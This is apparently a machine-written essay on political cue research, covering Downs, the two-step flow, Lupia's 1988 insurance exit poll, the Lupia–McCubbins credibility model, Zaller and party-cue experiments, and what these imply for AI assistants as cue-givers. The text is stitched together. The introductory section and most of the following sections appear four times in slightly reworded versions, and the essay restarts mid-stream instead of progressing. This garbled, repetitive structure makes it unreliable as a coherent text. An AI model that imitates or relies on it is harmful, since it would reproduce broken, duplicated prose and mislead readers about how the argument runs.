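# Should an AI assistant give political cues, and how neutral can it be?

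## How citizens take political cues, and how an assistant could give one

A political cue is a signal that lets a citizen form a political judgment without studying the matter. It can be a party's name beside a candidate's, a newspaper's endorsement, or a remark from a brother-in-law who follows the news. Political scientists use the term "cue-givers" for the people and organizations whose signals citizens rely on.

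AI assistants may now be joining the sources from which citizens take political cues. Here, an assistant means a consumer product such as ChatGPT, which combines a large language model (a program that produces text after training on vast amounts of it) with the company's standing instructions and filters. People occasionally bring politics to assistants. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public conversations. An assistant that answers a question about an election may give a cue whether or not its maker wants it to, and people disagree about what it should do. Some want it to lay out the facts without giving a verdict, and others want it to help each user vote by the user's own values. A third camp thinks it should state what the evidence supports, and a fourth would have many assistants argue openly for different sides.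 All four positions assume something about how cues work, which political scientists were studying long before AI assistants existed.

### Why people use cues

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why a sensible citizen might learn very little about politics. Reading up on a ballot measure takes an evening, but it benefits the voter only if her vote decides the result. If the right result is worth $1,000 to her and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it, voting the right way is worth a tenth of a cent. Downs concluded that most people will stay ignorant of most policy, and that those who vote anyway will leave much of the work of gathering and judging facts to others with similar aims.

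Citizens often take cues from people they know. In *Personal Influence* (1955), the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld asked women in Decatur, Illinois, whom they listened to on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. The influential people were mostly ordinary members of the same social circles who paid more attention to the media than their friends did. Katz and Lazarsfeld called them opinion leaders. The pattern, in which ideas travel from the media to attentive people and from them to everyone else, is known as the two-step flow. More recently, Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) reports research in which far more of citizens' attempts to persuade each other succeeded than backfired, even on divisive issues.

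Zu describes assistants as a new kind of go-between in this lineage. The comparison seems only partly right to me, because an assistant does both steps at once.

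## How citizens take political cues, and how an assistant could give one

A political cue is a signal that lets a citizen form a political judgment without studying the matter. Examples include a party's name beside a candidate's, a newspaper's endorsement, and a remark from a brother-in-law who follows the news. Political scientists use the term "cue-givers" for the people and organizations whose signals others rely on.

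AI assistants may now be giving political cues too. An assistant here means a consumer product such as ChatGPT, which combines a large language model (a program that produces text after training on vast amounts of it) with the company's standing instructions and filters. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public conversations with assistants. An assistant that answers a question about an election may give a cue whether or not the company wants it to, and people disagree about what it should do. Some want it to present the facts without giving a verdict, and others want it to help each user vote by the user's own values. A third group thinks it should state what the evidence supports, and a fourth wants many assistants to argue openly for different sides. All four positions rest on assumptions about how cues work, which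 political scientists were studying long before AI assistants existed.

### Why people use cues

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why a sensible citizen might learn very little about politics. Reading up on a ballot measure takes an evening, but the voter benefits only if her single vote decides the result. If the right result is worth $1,000 to her and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it, getting her vote right is worth a tenth of a cent to her. Downs concluded that most people will stay ignorant of most policy, and that those who vote anyway will rely on others with similar aims to gather and judge much of the information for them.

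Citizens often take political cues from people they know. The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, in *Personal Influence* (1955), asked women in Decatur, Illinois, whom they listened to on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. The influential people, whom Katz and Lazarsfeld called opinion leaders, were mostly ordinary members of the same circles who paid more attention to the media than their friends did. In the "two-step flow", ideas travel from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to everyone else. Citizens still persuade each other in conversation. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) describes research in which far more of these attempts succeeded than backfired, even on divisive issues.

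Zu treats assistants as a new kind of go-between in this lineage. Like an opinion leader, an assistant passes on in conversation what it has drawn from other people's writing. But it isn't part of the user's social circle, as the friend in Decatur was, so she can't judge it as she would a friend, by how that friend lives.

### Can a cue replace knowledge?

In November 1988 Californians voted on five rival ballot measures on insurance. Neither major party had backed any of them, so voters lacked the cue they use most. The industry's campaign cost $60 million, which the Los Angeles Times called a state record in *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. In a poll that the paper printed in *The State* (1988), 81% of respondents said the television commercials had made the issues more confusing, and 15% said they had made them more understandable.

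Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used this muddle to test whether a cue can replace detailed knowledge. He asked voters leaving the polls which measures would bring in no-fault insurance, discounts for good drivers, limits on lawyers' fees, and a ban on redlining (pricing by neighbourhood). He also checked whether they knew the insurance industry's position. According to *Shortcuts to Deliberation?* (Binder, Boudreau and Kousser, 2011), he then compared voters who knew the details, voters who knew only the industry's position, and voters who knew neither. Lupia assumed that drivers, who buy insurance, would take the industry's support as a reason to vote no.

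Voters who knew only the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters. The table shows how many percentage points separated each poorly informed group's vote from the vote of people who knew both the details and the industry's position.

| Measure | Main backer | Knew insurers' position | Did not know it | Knew it (corrected scale) | Did not know it (corrected scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
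| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | Dissident insurer Harry Miller | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | Consumer advocate Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | Insurance industry | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | Insurance industry | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

The last two columns come from a reanalysis of Lupia's data, posted for the article's 25th anniversary, which found a fault in the original knowledge scale. Lupia had given credit for leaving wrong options blank, so a respondent who skipped a question could be counted as knowing the answer. The scale would have put nearly half of random answer sheets in the well-informed group. On a scale that counts only the options people marked, people with the cue vote less like the informed than they did on the original scale, but still much more like them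 than people without the cue do.

An exit poll can't show that the cue affected how people voted, though, because people who know where insurers stand may differ from people who don't in other ways, such as how much they care. Nader was also a cue, and an easy one to get. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, 70% of voters viewed him favourably. His Proposition 103 was the only one of the five to pass, with 51.17% of the vote in the final count that the Los Angeles Times published.

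Voting like informed people is also only good if informed people vote for what they want. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested this in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* with an exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008. They studied Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview they asked whether voters favoured much more renewable power even if it meant higher bills, and some minutes later they asked how they had voted. The cue was the opposition of the gas and electric companies, which are about as close to an expert source as ballot campaigns offer, because they know how electricity is made and everyone can see their profit motive.

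Burnett and colleagues, like Lupia, found that people who knew the cue voted like people who knew the facts. But neither group matched their votes to their preferences any better than people who knew nothing about the measure. About 26% of the sample voted against their stated preference, mostly by favouring renewable power but voting no. Of those who favoured it, 35.7% voted no, while 12.5% of those who didn't favour it voted yes. The researchers concede that some of those no votes may not have been errors, since a supporter of renewable power could think Proposition 7 a bad law.

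Cues have a better record in other elections. Binder and colleagues describe exit polls on four casino measures from the same year. Voters who knew that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger supported the measures, and felt that he represented people like them, were ten points more likely to vote in line with their own views. Among the least informed voters, those who knew his position were fourteen points more likely to do so. I would not draw strong conclusions from either result alone.

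## How citizens take political cues, and how an assistant could give one

A political cue is a signal from a source that lets a citizen form a political judgment without studying the matter. Cues include a party's name beside a candidate's, a newspaper's endorsement, and a remark from a brother-in-law who follows the news. Political scientists call the sources of these signals cue-givers.

AI assistants may now be giving political cues too. An assistant here means a consumer product such as ChatGPT, which combines a large language model (a program that produces text after training on vast amounts of it) with the company's standing instructions and filters. People occasionally discuss politics with assistants. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public conversations. An assistant that answers a question about an election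 may give a cue even if its maker doesn't intend it, and people disagree about what it should do. Some want it to present the facts without giving a verdict, while others want it to help users vote by their own values. Others think it should state what the evidence supports, or want many assistants to argue openly for different sides. All of these views depend on assumptions about how cues work, which political scientists were studying long before AI assistants existed.

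### Why people use cues

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why a sensible citizen might learn very little about politics. Reading up on a ballot measure takes an evening, but it benefits the reader only if her single vote decides the result. Suppose the right result is worth $1,000 to a voter and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it. Getting her vote right is then worth a tenth of a cent to her. Downs concluded that most people will stay ignorant of most policy, and that those who vote anyway will rely on others with similar aims to gather and judge many of the facts for them.

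Citizens often take political cues from people they know. In *Personal Influence* (1955), the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld asked women in Decatur, Illinois, whom they listened to on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. The influential people, whom Katz and Lazarsfeld called opinion leaders, were mostly ordinary members of the same circles who paid more attention to the media than their friends did. In this "two-step flow", ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to everyone else. Ordinary conversation can still persuade people. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) describes research on persuasion between citizens in which far more attempts succeeded than backfired, even on divisive issues.

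Zu adds assistants to this tradition as a new kind of go-between. Like an opinion leader, an assistant passes on in conversation what it has learned from other people's writing. But it isn't part of the user's social circle, as the friend in Decatur was, so she can't judge it by what she knows of its life.

### Can a cue replace knowledge?

In November 1988 Californians faced five rival ballot measures on insurance. Neither major party had backed any of them, so voters lacked the cue they use most. The industry's campaign cost $60 million, a state record according to the Los Angeles Times article *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. In a poll the paper printed in *The State* (1988), 81% of respondents said the television commercials had made the issues more confusing, and 15% said they had made them more understandable.

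The political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used this confusion to test whether a cue can stand in for knowledge. He asked voters leaving the polls which measures would bring in no-fault insurance, discounts for good drivers, limits on lawyers' fees, and a ban on redlining (pricing by neighbourhood). He also checked whether they knew the insurance industry's position. Binder, Boudreau and Kousser (2011), in *Shortcuts to Deliberation?*, describe him as comparing three groups: voters who knew the details, voters who knew only the industry's position, and voters who knew neither. Lupia assumed that drivers, who buy insurance, would treat the industry's support as a reason to vote no.

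Voters who knew only the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each poorly informed group's vote was from that of people who had both the details and the cue.

| Measure | Main backer | Knew insurers' position | Did not know it | Knew it (corrected scale) | Did not know it (corrected scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
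| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | Dissident insurer Harry Miller | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | Consumer advocate Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | Insurance industry | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | Insurance industry | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

The last two columns come from a reanalysis of Lupia's data, posted for the article's 25th anniversary, which found a fault in the original knowledge scale. Lupia gave credit for leaving wrong options blank, so a respondent who skipped a question could be counted as knowing the answer. Nearly half of random answer sheets would have been classed as well-informed. On a scale that counts only the options people marked, people with the cue match informed voters less closely, but they still vote much more like them than people without the cue do.

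An exit poll can't show that the cue changed how people voted, though. People who know where insurers stand may differ from people who don't in other ways, such as how much they care. Nader was also a cue, and an easy one to come by. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, 70% of voters viewed him favourably. His Proposition 103 was the only one of the five to pass, with 51.17% of the vote in the final count that the Los Angeles Times published.

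Voting like informed people is only good if informed people vote for what they want. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested this in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* with an exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008. They asked about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities draw half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview they asked whether voters favoured much more renewable power even if their bills rose, and some minutes later they asked how they had voted. The cue was the opposition of the gas and electric companies, which are about as close to an expert source as a ballot campaign offers because they know how to generate electricity and everyone can see their profit motive.

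Burnett and colleagues found, as Lupia had, that people who knew the cue voted like people who knew the facts. But neither group matched votes to preferences any better than people who knew nothing about the measure. About 26% of the sample voted against their stated preference, and most of these voters favoured renewable power but voted no. Among those who favoured it, 35.7% voted no, while only 12.5% of those who didn't favour it voted yes. The three researchers concede that some of those no votes may not have been errors, since a supporter of renewable power could think Proposition 7 a bad law.

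Cues have worked better in other elections. Binder and colleagues describe exit polls on four casino measures from the same year. Voters who knew that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger supported the measures, and felt that he represented people like them, were ten points more likely to vote in line with their own views. Among the least informed voters, those who knew his position were fourteen points more likely to do so. So cues sometimes help and sometimes make no visible difference, which may depend partly on who gives them.

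### When a source deserves belief

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when a listener should believe a speaker whose claims she can't check. Lupia lays out the model in *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (2004). A voter can support a measure or leave things as they are. A speaker, who can lie, tells her that the measure is "better" or "worse" for her. She doesn't know whether the measure is good for her (probability *b*), whether the speaker shares her interests (probability *c*), or whether he knows anything (probability *k*).

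Take a speaker who certainly does know. If he shares her interests he tells the truth, and if his interests oppose hers he lies. Write *G* for what she gains by supporting a good measure and *L* for what she loses by supporting a bad one. On hearing "better", she should go along only if *cbG* is at least (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)*L*. On hearing "worse", she should go along only if *c*(1 − *b*)*L* is at least (1 − *c*)*bG*. Let *R* = *bG* / (1 − *b*)*L*, which measures how attractive the measure looked before anyone spoke. The two conditions then combine into one line:

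(1 − *c*)/*c* ≤ *R* ≤ *c*/(1 − *c*)

If *c* is below one half, the left side is bigger than the right, so no value of *R* satisfies the inequality. Lupia proves a general version that covers speakers who may be ignorant: a speaker can persuade only if the listener thinks it more likely than not that they share interests, and thinks the speaker might know what he is talking about. Even a trusted source may not change a voter's decision. With *c* at 0.7, *R* has to lie between about 0.43 and 2.33 for the source to matter. A voter who is already 80% sure that yes is the better vote, with equal stakes either way, has an *R* of 4 and will vote yes whatever the source tells her.

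A listener can have reason to believe a speaker even when they don't share interests. A penalty for lying, or the chance that someone will check the claim, can make honesty the better choice even for a speaker who wishes the listener ill. And if speaking takes effort or money, she can infer from his decision to speak that he has a stake. In laboratory experiments, Lupia and McCubbins paid volunteers a dollar for each coin toss they called correctly, after hearing "heads" or "tails" from an adviser who might profit from their mistakes. When the penalty or the risk of exposure was large enough, people believed the advisers and chose well. Otherwise, they had little reason to believe the advisers and little basis for choosing well.

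However, a voter can be persuaded by a source just because she believes it is knowledgeable and on her side. That belief has to be true for her to choose well.

A telephone experiment with 1,464 people tested the same idea on media figures. Interviewers asked whether spending money on more prisons was a good idea. One fifth of the participants heard only that question. The rest were also told that either Rush Limbaugh, a conservative talk-show host, or Phil Donahue, a liberal one, supported or opposed the spending. These participants then rated how much the host knew about the subject and how often they agreed with him. The lower these two ratings were, the less the host influenced their answers. Lupia argues that ideology matters to listeners mainly as a clue to knowledge and trust. However, the ratings came after the opinion question, so some people may have rated a host higher because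 he had just agreed with them.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a voter is 50% sure that a measure is good for her, and a source endorses it. If the source shares her interests, it judges correctly 80% of the time. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it shares them. How sure should she now be that the measure is good for her?

That depends on what she thinks happens in the other 30% of cases. Suppose a source that doesn't share her interests has a 50% chance of endorsing any measure, good or bad. Then a good measure wins the endorsement with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, and a bad one with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. Since she began at even odds, her confidence that the measure is good rises to 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.29), or 71%.

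Suppose instead that its interests are opposed to hers, so that it endorses what is bad for her 80% of the time. A good measure now wins the endorsement with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and a bad one with probability 0.38. Her confidence rises only to 62%. Other degrees of trust give other answers:

| Chance that interests are shared | Confidence if the source is otherwise uninformative | Confidence if it is otherwise opposed |
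| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 71% | 62% |
| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 30% | 59% | 38% |
| 0% | 50% | 20% |

In the right-hand column, an endorsement is uninformative when the chance of shared interests is 50%, the threshold in Lupia and McCubbins's proof. Below 50%, it becomes a reason to vote no, which is how Lupia expected Californian drivers to treat endorsements from their insurers. A known opponent is therefore quite a good cue-giver. Cues do harm when voters misjudge the source. A voter who believes the chance of shared interests is 70%, when it is really 30%, will feel 62% sure of a measure when they should be 38% sure.

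A voter can also mistakenly count a repeated endorsement as new evidence. If two independent sources of the merely uninformative kind endorse the measure, her confidence should rise from 71% to about 86%, but it should stay at 71% if one is only repeating the other. A voter who reads an endorsement in the newspaper and then sees the same opinion in an assistant's answer can't easily tell whether the two are independent.

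### Hearing a message and accepting it

This arithmetic assumes the voter has heard the cue and knows whose it is, but voters often haven't heard it or don't know its source. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, by coming across it and understanding it, and then accept it. The chance that the message changes someone's mind is the probability of receiving it multiplied by the probability of accepting it once it is received.

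Political awareness makes people more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it, because they are better at noticing when it clashes with their values. Suppose an inattentive voter has a 10% chance of receiving an argument and a 90% chance of accepting it if she does. For an averagely attentive voter, the chances are 50% and 60%, and for a political obsessive, 90% and 20%. The averagely attentive voter is then the most likely to change her mind, with a 30% chance, compared with 9% for the inattentive voter and 18% for the obsessive.

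In Zaller's model, cues are the background information that lets someone see that an argument comes from the other side. Without them, she can't resist it on those grounds, however strong her values. Zaller argues that when people answer a pollster, they roughly average whichever considerations they have accepted and happen to have in mind.

An assistant seems to disrupt both steps. Users read answers to questions they asked, so even someone who never watches the news is likely to receive the message. The answers also seldom carry a party label, though labels matter when someone attaches them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the respondent's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%.

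### Party cues against policy content

The party label is the best-studied cue. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen showed 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. In one version, the proposal was more generous than any real programme, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. In the other, it was harsher than any real programme, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of eighteen months. Cohen also told half the students that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and told the other half the reverse.

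On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the proposal 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without it. When the proposal had no party label, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the harsh one, but with labels, neither side consistently preferred the version that fitted its ideology. The students rated the influence of the proposal's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, and the influence of typical Democrats' or Republicans' views at 3.25. A later study in the series suggested that a party's position sways people by changing their view of the policy's likely effects and the values it serves.

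Cohen's result should be discounted somewhat because he picked committed partisans and excluded seven of them. He also delivered the cue along with quotations from politicians on both sides, so the students got some argument with their party label. They also paid some attention to the content, since they liked a proposal better when it went against its sponsors' reputation, such as a generous plan from Republicans.

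Something similar happens outside the laboratory. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa used two real welfare reforms in Finland as a natural experiment and found that voters' views moved with the measures their own parties had begun. The students' case leaves open how much policy content can influence a wider public. In a 2009 experiment with 4,019 American adults, Adam Berinsky described a possible military intervention in South Korea. Saying that both parties supported it, rather than opposed it, raised public support by 12% to 22%. Changing the reasons for the intervention and its likely casualties moved support by 5% to 12%.

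John Bullock, in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), thought that experiments like these had given their subjects too little information. People who have read only a sentence or two about a policy can hardly weigh its merits against a party's opinion. In his own two experiments, a fair amount of detail about the policy influenced people at least as much as the party cue did, and the cue did not stop them thinking about the policy. He added that people rarely have that much detail in real life. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague similarly found that clear policy information weakened the influence of party cues, while urging people to think harder had no measurable effect.

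A party cue might also do harm by making people less receptive to arguments from the other side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They used 48 messages on 24 policy issues, each containing arguments and evidence against the position of the respondent's own party leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The leader's position moved opinions, but the messages were about as persuasive with the contrary cue as without it. For example, an argument that would shift people five points towards a policy when they don't know their leader's view would still shift them about five points when they know the leader opposes it. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand says that partisans treat the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combine them.

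Brailey and Kelly (2024) reran the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and the result held up. However, the leaders in the experiment stated their positions without the talking points that friendly media usually supply. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* adds the limit stated in its title. Still, I know of nothing here that supports the idea that people listen only to their party.

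## How citizens take political cues, and how an assistant could give one

A political cue is a signal that lets a citizen form a political judgment without studying the matter. Examples include a party's name beside a candidate's, a newspaper's endorsement, and a remark by a brother-in-law who follows the news. Political scientists use the term "cue-givers" for the people and organizations whose signals others use.

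AI assistants may now be joining them. An assistant here means a consumer product such as ChatGPT, which combines a large language model (a program that produces text after training on vast amounts of it) with the company's standing instructions and filters. People occasionally discuss politics with assistants. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public conversations. An assistant that answers a question about an election may give a cue whether or not its maker wants it to, and people disagree about what it should do. Some want it to lay out the facts without giving a verdict, and others want it to help each user vote by the user's own values. A third group thinks it should state what the evidence supports, and a fourth wants many assistants to argue openly for different sides. All four groups assume something about how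 cues work, a subject political scientists were studying long before AI assistants existed.

### Why people use cues

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why a sensible citizen might learn very little about politics. Reading up on a ballot measure takes an evening, but it benefits the voter only if her vote decides the result. If the right result is worth $1,000 to her and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it, voting correctly is worth a tenth of a cent to her. Downs concluded that most people will stay ignorant of most policy, and that those who vote anyway will leave much of the gathering and judging of facts to others with similar aims.

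Citizens often take political cues from people they know. The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, in *Personal Influence* (1955), asked women in Decatur, Illinois, whom they listened to on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. The influential people, whom Katz and Lazarsfeld called opinion leaders, were mostly ordinary members of the same circles who paid more attention to the media than their friends did. In this "two-step flow", ideas travel from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to everyone else. Citizens can still persuade one another. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) describes research in which far more of their attempts succeeded than backfired, even on divisive issues.

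Zu describes assistants as a new kind of go-between in this lineage. An assistant passes on in conversation what it has drawn from other people's writing, as an opinion leader does. But unlike the friend in Decatur, it isn't part of the user's social circle, so she can't judge it from personal acquaintance.

### Can a cue replace knowledge?

In November 1988 Californians faced five rival ballot measures on insurance. Neither major party had lined up behind any of them, so voters lacked the cue they use most. The insurance industry spent $60 million on its campaign, a state record according to the Los Angeles Times (*Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*). In a poll that the paper printed in *The State* (1988), 81% of respondents said the television commercials had made the issues more confusing, and 15% said they had made them more understandable.

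The political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used this muddle to test whether a cue can stand in for knowledge. He surveyed voters as they left the polls, asking which measures would bring in no-fault insurance, discounts for good drivers, limits on lawyers' fees, and a ban on redlining (pricing by neighbourhood). He also checked whether they knew the insurance industry's position. *Shortcuts to Deliberation?* (Binder, Boudreau and Kousser, 2011) describes the three groups he could then compare: voters who knew the details, voters who knew only the industry's position, and voters who knew neither. Lupia assumed that drivers, who buy insurance, would take the industry's support as a reason to vote no.

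Voters who knew only the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters. The table shows how far, in percentage points, each poorly informed group's vote was from the vote of people who knew both the details and the industry's position.

| Measure | Main backer | Knew insurers' position | Did not know it | Knew it (corrected scale) | Did not know it (corrected scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
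| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | Dissident insurer Harry Miller | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | Consumer advocate Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | Insurance industry | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | Insurance industry | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

The last two columns come from a reanalysis of Lupia's data, published 25 years after the original article, that corrected a fault in the article's knowledge scale. Lupia had given credit for leaving wrong options blank, so a respondent who skipped a question could score like one who knew the answer. The scale would have classed nearly half of purely random answer sheets as well informed. On a scale that counts only the options people marked, people with the cue vote less like the informed than they did on Lupia's scale, but still much more like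 them than people without the cue do.

An exit poll can't show that the cue affected how people voted, though. People who know where insurers stand may differ from people who don't in other ways, including how much they care. Nader was also a cue, and an easy one to come by, since 70% of voters in the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll* viewed him favourably. His Proposition 103 was the only one of the five to pass, with 51.17% of the vote in the final count that the Los Angeles Times published.

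Voting like informed people is also good only if informed people vote for what they want. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested this in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* with an exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008. Early in the interview, they asked whether voters favoured much more renewable power even if it meant higher bills. Some minutes later, they asked how those voters had voted on Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities draw half their power from renewable sources by 2025. The cue was the opposition of the gas and electric companies. These companies are about as close to an expert source as a ballot campaign offers, since they know how to generate electricity and everyone can see their profit motive.

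Burnett and colleagues found, as Lupia had, that people who knew the cue voted like people who knew the facts. But neither group's votes matched their preferences any better than those of people who knew nothing about the measure. About 26% of the sample voted against their stated preference, mostly by voting no despite favouring renewable power. Of those who favoured it, 35.7% voted no, while 12.5% of those who didn't favour it voted yes. The researchers concede that some of those no votes may not have been errors, since a supporter of renewable power could think Proposition 7 a bad law.

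Cues have a better record in other elections. Binder and colleagues describe exit polls on four casino measures from the same year. Voters who knew that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger supported the measures, and felt that he represented people like them, were ten points more likely to vote in line with their own views. Among the least informed voters, those who knew his position were fourteen points more likely to do so. Cues sometimes help and sometimes make no visible difference, perhaps partly because of who gives them.

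### When a source deserves belief

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when a listener should believe a speaker whose claims she can't check. *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) lays out the model. A voter can support a measure or leave things as they are. A speaker tells her that the measure is "better" or "worse" for her, and he can lie. She doesn't know whether the measure is good for her (probability *b*), whether the speaker shares her interests (*c*), or whether he knows anything (*k*).

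Take a speaker who certainly does know. If he shares her interests he tells the truth, and if his interests run against hers he lies. Write *G* for what she gains by supporting a good measure and *L* for what she loses by supporting a bad one. On hearing "better", she should go along only if *cbG* is at least (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)*L*. On hearing "worse", she should go along only if *c*(1 − *b*)*L* is at least (1 − *c*)*bG*. Let *R* stand for *bG* divided by (1 − *b*)*L*, which measures how attractive the measure looked before anyone spoke. The two conditions then combine into one line:

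(1 − *c*)/*c* ≤ *R* ≤ *c*/(1 − *c*)

If *c* is below one half, the left side is bigger than the right and no value of *R* fits. Lupia proves a more general result that covers speakers who may be ignorant: a speaker can persuade only if the listener thinks they probably have interests in common and that there is some chance the speaker knows the subject. Even a trusted source changes nothing if *R* is outside the range. With *c* at 0.7, the range is about 0.43 to 2.33. A voter who is already 80% sure that yes is the better vote, with equal stakes either way, has an *R* of 4 and will vote yes whatever the source tells her.

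A listener can also have reason to believe a speaker who doesn't share her interests. A penalty for lying, or the chance that someone will check the claim, can make honesty the better choice even for a speaker who wishes her ill. And if speaking takes money or effort, she can infer from his speaking that he has a stake in the matter. In the laboratory, Lupia and McCubbins paid volunteers a dollar for each coin toss they called correctly. Before each call, they heard "heads" or "tails" from an adviser who might profit from their mistakes. When the penalty for lying or the risk of exposure was large enough, the volunteers tended to believe the adviser and call the toss correctly.

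A source can persuade a voter if she merely thinks it is knowledgeable and on her side, but to choose well, she has to be right about both.

A telephone experiment with 1,464 people tested the same idea on media figures. Interviewers asked whether spending money on more prisons was a good idea. One fifth of the sample heard only the question. The rest also heard that a talk-show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending. They then rated how much the host knew about the subject and how often they agreed with him. Hosts had less influence on people who gave them lower ratings on these two measures, and Lupia argues that ideology matters to listeners mainly as a clue to a speaker's knowledge and trustworthiness. The ratings came after the opinion question, so some people may have rated a host higher because he had just agreed with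 them.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much a cue should count. A voter is 50% sure that a measure is good for her, and then a source endorses it. She thinks it 70% likely that the source shares her interests, and sources that do are right 80% of the time. How sure should she now be that the measure is good for her?

That depends on what she expects in the other 30% of cases. Suppose a source without shared interests endorses good and bad measures alike half the time. Then the source endorses a good measure with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, and a bad one with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. Since she began at even odds, an endorsement raises her confidence that the measure is good to 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.29), or 71%.

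Suppose instead that such a source wants the opposite of what she wants, so that it endorses a measure that is bad for her 80% of the time and a good one 20% of the time. A good measure now wins the endorsement with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and a bad one with probability 0.38. Her confidence rises only to 62%. Other degrees of trust give other answers:

| Chance of shared interests | Confidence if the source is otherwise uninformative | Confidence if it is otherwise hostile |
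| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 71% | 62% |
| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 30% | 59% | 38% |
| 0% | 50% | 20% |

In the right-hand column, an endorsement is worthless when the chance of shared interests is 50%, the threshold in Lupia and McCubbins's proof. Below that, it becomes a reason to vote no, which is how Lupia expected Californian drivers to treat their insurers' endorsements. A known opponent is therefore quite a good cue-giver. Voters are misled when they misjudge the source. If a voter puts the chance of shared interests at 70% when it is really 30%, they will feel 62% sure of a measure when they should be 38% sure.

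Repetition can also mislead a voter. If two independent sources of the merely uninformative kind endorse the measure, her confidence should rise from 71% to about 86%, but it should stay at 71% if one is only repeating the other. A voter who reads an endorsement in the newspaper and then sees the same opinion in an assistant's answer can't easily tell whether the two are independent.

### Hearing a message and accepting it

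This arithmetic assumes that the voter has heard the cue and knows whose it is, which is often false. John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, by coming across it and understanding it, and then accept it. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received.

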